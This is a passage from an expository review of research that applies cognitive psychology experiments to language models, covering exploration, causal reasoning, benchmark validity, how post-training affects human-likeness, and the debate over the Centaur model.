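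They also changed the prompt in an experiment on five models. One instruction told the model to break the problem into steps, and another told it to step back and identify the general principles first. Breaking the problem down raised accuracy in probabilistic reasoning by 9 per cent, against 3 per cent for stepping back. In the two-step task, stepping back increased model-based play by 119 per cent, against 65 per cent for breaking the problem down. Model-based and model-free players earn the same on average in that task, so the change in how the models played did not necessarily raise their earnings. The comparison shows that a model's strategy can depend on how much it writes before it answers, but not why one instruction suits one task better.

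### Was passive training to blame?

Binz and Schulz attributed GPT-3's failures to how it learned. People learn by asking questions and acting on the world, while GPT-3 had only received text and predicted the next word. A system that has never had to look for information might well not learn to explore, and they argued that knowledge about interventions is hard or impossible to acquire from a passive stream of data. They recommended letting future systems interact with the world.

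The argument about passive training fits the exploration result better than the causal result. The prompt described the causal structure of the wine casks, so GPT-3 did not have to discover it. Passive training may make causal knowledge hard to acquire, but that alone doesn't explain why a model fails to use knowledge it has just been given.

Later models were better at exploring. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared people with models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on two slot-machine tasks, testing the models with and without "thinking", or written reasoning. In ten-round games with two machines whose average payouts stayed fixed, thinking raised the models' directed exploration to the human level. In a 300-round game with four machines whose averages drifted, thinking helped, but the models still fell short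 of people. Players in that game have to keep returning to machines that paid poorly earlier, since they may have improved.

Thinking cannot give a model new experience of the world during a short game, so part of the earlier failure probably came from having to answer at once. The result does not rule out Binz and Schulz's explanation, because developers train many thinking models by rewarding successful attempts, which is less passive than predicting text. A study by Nie and colleagues, described in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), is harder to reconcile with that explanation. Models in the study explored better after further training on records of choices made by optimal algorithms, so they improved by learning from examples of exploration that was not their own.

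Some models still explored poorly. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), people and models tried to create as many new elements as possible by combining ones they already had. Most models did worse than people, partly because they decided too soon. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that models learned slowly and stuck rigidly to their choices in two-machine games. Raising the temperature made their behaviour look more varied but didn't change the underlying strategy, so adding randomness does not replace looking for information.

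The newer evidence on causal reasoning is more favourable. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, told more than 20 models that two independent causes could each produce the same effect. If the effect has occurred and one cause is known to be present, the other becomes less likely. For example, a wet lawn is weaker evidence of rain if the sprinkler is known to have been running. Most of the models made this adjustment more strongly than people, who make it too weakly, and followed the stated causal structure more strictly. They generally did so even when random strings of letters replaced the variable names, which makes it hard to answer from familiar facts.

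These models could use a causal structure given in a prompt, which GPT-3 had failed to do. But Dettki and colleagues did not test whether the models distinguish seeing from doing, so their study does not show whether current models would pass the wine-cask task.

### Larger suites and the return of the single score

Researchers have since built much larger collections of experiments. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, converted 258 experiments from 100 papers into a common format and gave them to 50 models. The best model accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in people's average answers on the text experiments. By comparison, answers from one half of the human participants accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the other half's answers, after a correction for sample size.

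They also tested for contamination by asking models to name the paper behind each experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 29 of 175 correctly, but it did not match people significantly better on the experiments it recognized more closely. This is only partly reassuring, since a model may have learned a paper's results without being able to recall its title. CogGym cannot yet run tasks in which one choice affects what comes next, such as the horizon task and the two-step task.

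In *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 25 tasks in which a model's choices affect the situations it faces next. Many earlier studies, including the work on Centaur, gave a model the record of a human participant and asked it to predict that person's next choice, so the model never had to recover from its own mistakes. A model that makes its own choices may reach situations that no human participant encountered, so Cao and colleagues trained a small neural network on human data for each task and used it to estimate how likely a person would be to make each of the model's choices.

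They found that giving three recent models a memory of earlier trials raised this score, mostly by making their choices more predictable. To see how that can happen, suppose people choose option A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that people would make each choice. An agent that chooses exactly as people do scores 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 ≈ −0.61, while one that always chooses A gets a better score for human-likeness, ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36.

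A version of the two-step task set in a castle gave a similar result. GPT-5.6 Luna, with its full history available, scored above the human reference, yet it repeated its first choice of door 95.8 per cent of the time. The network that imitated people did so 49.5 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues found this by comparing whole sequences of choices. They also calculated a second measure that does not reward repetition, but only for models whose probabilities are available. Both checks depend on the network's predictions about situations that people rarely reached. They suggest a more direct test, which would put people in those situations and record what they do.

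## Are human results the right yardstick for a language model?

In the balloon task, people who take more risks with the balloon also tend to report taking more risks in everyday life. That link is one reason psychologists consider the task a valid test of risk-taking, meaning that it measures what they use it to measure. Coda-Forno and colleagues, who included the task in CogBench, acknowledge that nobody had yet shown such links for language models. They found, against their expectations, that proprietary models took more risks with the balloon than open-source ones, other things being equal. Without evidence that the task is valid for models, though, a bank can't conclude that a model that takes risks with the balloon will also give reckless advice about loans.

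### What a human test needs before a model takes it

In *Is Machine Psychology here?*, Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024) set out seven requirements for giving human tests to language models. They adapted the requirements from professional standards for testing people.

| Requirement | What the researcher must do |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Show that scores stay stable when the test is repeated or reworded |
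| Validity | Show that the test measures the intended trait or ability in a model |
| Suitability | Use a format that the model can take in and answer |
| Non-disclosure | Make sure the training data does not contain the test |
| Validity for all models | Show validity separately for each model in a comparison |
| Valid translation | Check any version in another language |
| Transparency | Report the model, prompts and settings so that others can repeat the test |

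Löhn and colleagues then reviewed 25 studies from 2022 and 2023, and none gave evidence of meeting every requirement that applied. They judged that one of these, Binz and Schulz's GPT-3 study, discussed validity and contamination but took no action on either. That is fair about validity but harsh about contamination, since Binz and Schulz altered some of their vignettes and used generated tasks to guard against it.

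Meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet. At a temperature of zero, a model's scores are repeatable, but its answers represent only a small part of what it might do and don't show whether it would answer a reworded question the same way. Similarly, a researcher who rewrites a test to avoid contamination needs new evidence that the rewritten test is valid.

Researchers can collect such evidence without comparing models to people. Löhn and colleagues single out a study by Serapio-García and colleagues, who compared models' scores on personality tests with the traits evident in text the same models wrote. The scores were more valid for larger, instruction-tuned models, so a questionnaire may work for one model but not another. Researchers could check the balloon task in a similar way by testing whether models that take more risks in it also give riskier financial advice.

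Löhn and colleagues also advise against comparing the scores of people and models for now. They argue that a model has no body or daily life, so a trait such as anxiety may need a separate definition for models. This advice is sound for a claim such as "this model is more anxious than most people", but too broad for a plain comparison of behaviour. A researcher can report that a model stopped inflating the balloon earlier than people did without assuming that the two share a trait.

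Tests for human biases are designed to catch mistakes that people make, so they may also miss mistakes that only a model would make. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*, a letter to the journal that published the GPT-3 study, Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023) called for work that extends beyond human biases. They noted that Binz and Schulz had acknowledged that GPT-3's humanlike answers might come from its training data. Binz and Schulz do not appear to have published a reply, but their tasks on exploration and planning already extended somewhat beyond biases.

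### One participant or many?

Binz and Schulz left open whether a language model counts as one participant or many. Löhn and colleagues found that researchers had treated single models both ways, and they doubt that a model qualifies as an individual. A model may contradict itself from one prompt to the next, but it doesn't always behave like a crowd either. In a 2023 study by Park and colleagues, a model's answers to some questions varied much as a human population's do, but on other questions it gave the same answer every time.

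In their chapter on machine psychology, Palminteri and Nicolas Yax use the term "umwelt" for the way a model perceives and interacts with the world. A researcher should consider this when choosing a task and when judging, before the experiment, how likely the model is to have the ability being tested. For example, a person playing the balloon task may grow nervous watching a balloon swell, while a model reads a sentence about each pump. Whatever makes people cautious may have no counterpart in the model, even if both stop pumping at the same point.

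How a researcher collects the answers also matters. A hundred runs of one prompt at a temperature of zero are not really equivalent to a sample of a hundred participants. A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can instead compare them with the proportion of people who choose each option, and so measure how closely the model matches people without deciding how many participants it counts as.

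### Scoring a forecast of human choices

Binz's largest study of language models, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), works this way. Researchers from many institutions contributed to the study's dataset, Psych-201, which contains transcripts from hundreds of experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. In one experiment, participants see invented and real compounds, such as "bunkpunk" and "seaplane", and press a key to indicate whether each is an English word. The model reads the instructions and everything else that precedes a given response, then assigns a probability to that response.

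The score is the negative log-likelihood, which is −ln p for a response to which the model gave probability p, averaged over all responses. Lower is better. Suppose again that people choose option A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 scores 0.61, while a model that gives A a probability of 0.99 scores

−(0.7 × ln 0.99 + 0.3 × ln 0.01) ≈ 1.39.

Both models favour A, but the overconfident one does much worse. It would have done better by treating the choice as a coin toss, which scores 0.69. Rigidity scored well on Cao and colleagues' measure, but it is a disadvantage here because the model has to forecast people's choices.

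### Does post-training make models more human-like or less?

The Psych-201 results seem to contradict CogBench, which had found that models with RLHF were closer to people.

| | CogBench | Psych-201 study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 35 proprietary and open models, the newest from about 2023 | Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, all open |
| Comparison | Models with RLHF against models without it | Post-trained models against their own base models |
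| Model's job | Make its own choices, at a temperature of zero | Assign probabilities to a person's responses |
| Measure | Distance from people across ten behavioural metrics | Negative log-likelihood |
| Result | Average distance 11.7 per cent smaller with RLHF | Worse prediction after post-training |

Binz and colleagues report the loss as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values. The average d was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, so these effects are very small, but the base model did better in almost every direct comparison.

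The gap has widened in the Qwen family, from an average d of 0.02 for instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Post-training now loses more of what the base model had learned about people. Newer assistants don't necessarily predict people worse than older ones did, though, because the base models improved over the same period.

Post-training might only make a model more confident in its answers, as in the example with 0.7 and 0.99. Binz and colleagues tested this by measuring accuracy, meaning how often people chose the option the model rated most likely. If only confidence rose, that option would stay the same and so would accuracy, which in the example would be 70 per cent for both models. Accuracy fell as well, so post-training must have changed which option was rated most likely in some cases. Overconfidence may still explain part of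 the poorer fit to human data. The researchers could find out how much by adjusting each model's overall confidence to suit the human data and then comparing the scores again.

The prompt format doesn't explain the loss either. Assistants normally receive text in a conversational layout, which the main analysis left out. When Binz and colleagues added it, the assistants did even worse.

Differences in the models chosen explain more of the disagreement with CogBench. Some of CogBench's models without RLHF were not base models because they had been through other kinds of post-training, and several were versions of LLaMA-2 adapted to accept longer texts. The models with RLHF included GPT-4 and Claude, which differ from the rest in many ways besides RLHF. The 11.7 per cent figure compares the averages of these two mixed groups, so it is weak evidence about what RLHF does to a given model. The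 Psych-201 study gives stronger evidence because it compares models with their own base versions.

The studies also measure different things. At a temperature of zero, CogBench records only a model's most probable option, so it cannot detect a change in confidence. This doesn't fully explain why the studies disagree, because the Psych-201 study found a loss even in accuracy. But the Psych-201 study also has models predict the next response in someone else's session, while CogBench has them play the game themselves. Predicting the next response is close to what a base model learns to do, and a model could become worse at it while its own play became more humanlike. Running both tests on the same pairs of models would show whether this happens.

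A study of GPT-3 is harder to reconcile with Psych-201. *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024) compared the original GPT-3 with an instruction-tuned version and one trained with RLHF. The tasks covered subject-verb agreement, sentence acceptability and knowledge of everyday events. The RLHF version was significantly more humanlike, including in its mistakes, and its uncertainty closely tracked how much people disagreed with each other. These are language tasks, and Binz and colleagues found the greatest losses in psycholinguistics and reasoning.

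The age of the models may be part of the answer. Post-training did Qwen2 almost no harm, so it may have done even less to a model as old as GPT-3. That would explain a smaller loss but not a gain. The gain might come from understanding the task, because a base model may not treat a question as something to answer, and RLHF trains it to do so. A Psych-201 transcript already includes many earlier responses, so the base model has less to learn from post-training. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by giving both kinds of model the same questions with and without earlier responses.

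To explain the pattern across areas, Binz and colleagues suggest that base models should predict people well on language tasks because they are models of human language, and that training for correct reasoning may overwrite the biases they absorbed from human writing. Humanlike errors did disappear in ChatGPT, which fits this explanation, but the study did not test it directly.

### Telling the model who the participant is

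Researchers often try to make a model more humanlike by giving it a persona, a description of the person it should imitate. Binz and colleagues did this by adding a short mock interview before each transcript, containing whatever they knew about the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results. The interview made practically no difference, with effects ranging from a d of −0.02 (slightly harmful) to 0.02. The personas did not help even in experiments on development, where behaviour is known to vary with age.

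This result is compatible with earlier studies, which found that personas can reproduce the answers of whole populations. A persona may shift a model's average answer towards that of a group without helping it predict what any one member will do. The Psych-201 transcripts also contain the participant's own earlier responses, which may be more informative than age or nationality. Analysing only each participant's first response would show whether personas help when the model has no earlier responses to use.

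### Centaur and its critics

Post-training can also make a model more humanlike, if the developer trains it for that. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, which covers 160 experiments and is a forerunner of Psych-201. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. They trained the model to predict only people's responses, not the surrounding text.

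On participants left out of its training data, Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for specialized models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. This means that Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, while Llama gave it 56 per cent and the specialized models 57 per cent. Centaur also predicted people better than Llama did when the two-step task featured magic carpets instead of spaceships, when a slot-machine game had a third machine, and in logical reasoning, which its training had not covered. Unlike GPT-3, it explored about as much as people do when it played the horizon task by itself.

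The Psych-201 study tested Centaur again on tasks outside its training data and found an average improvement of d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10). The losses in other models therefore come from what developers currently train for, not from post-training itself. Centaur also moved closer to people on CogBench's metrics, so the two ways of measuring human-likeness sometimes agree.

None of this shows that Centaur reaches its predictions by the process people use. A tide table compiled from old records can be accurate without any information about the moon. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur was using a shortcut in the four tasks where it had matched people best. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always answer J, Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that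 it does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial patterns in the data.

The false instruction is weak evidence for this. Centaur is meant to predict what the participant will do, and the transcript after the instruction showed the participant pressing other keys as well. A person asked to predict the next response would sensibly ignore the instruction too. Another of Liu and Ding's tests is more damaging. They deleted everything except the sequence of keys that the participant had pressed, and Centaur still beat the specialized models on two of the four tasks. It could only have used habits such as repeating a key or alternating between keys. People do have these habits, but the habits reveal little about how somebody learns which tree grows best in which garden, as one of the tasks required.

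Centaur predicted significantly better with the full text on every task, so it was not relying only on people's habits. But its gain on new tasks doesn't show how much it relies on those habits, because people may well bring the same ones to a new experiment.

Bowers, a professor at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues make a broader case in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They value the Psych-101 data but argue that Centaur was never severely tested and lacks the basic limits of a human mind. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, their own tests found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's. A person can usually repeat only about seven digits after hearing them once, while a language model has the whole list in its prompt. The Centaur paper reports that the model's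 uncertainty helps predict how long people take to respond. This finding is compatible with the criticism, since a model can predict people's delays without being subject to whatever causes them.

Bowers and his colleagues add that even a perfect imitation might explain nothing. Pirolli (2025) similarly argues in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". Pirolli also notes that Binz's team toned down its claims between the preprint and the published paper.

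Binz and his coauthors do not appear to have published a formal reply to Bowers or to Liu and Ding. But Binz had already conceded part of the point to The New York Times when Centaur came out. Asked whether Centaur offered a new theory of the mind, he said it "doesn't really do that yet, at least not out of the box". He hoped researchers would use it as a benchmark for new theories.

The Centaur paper contains an example of this use. People had chosen between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was given the data and suggested a rule that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and found that in these people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority.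 The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. The resulting model fitted the data as well as Centaur did and was still simple enough to understand. They could use Centaur's predictions to find the choices the rule had missed whether or not Centaur works like a mind. The explanation came from the researchers, and it covers one experiment with fewer than 100 participants.
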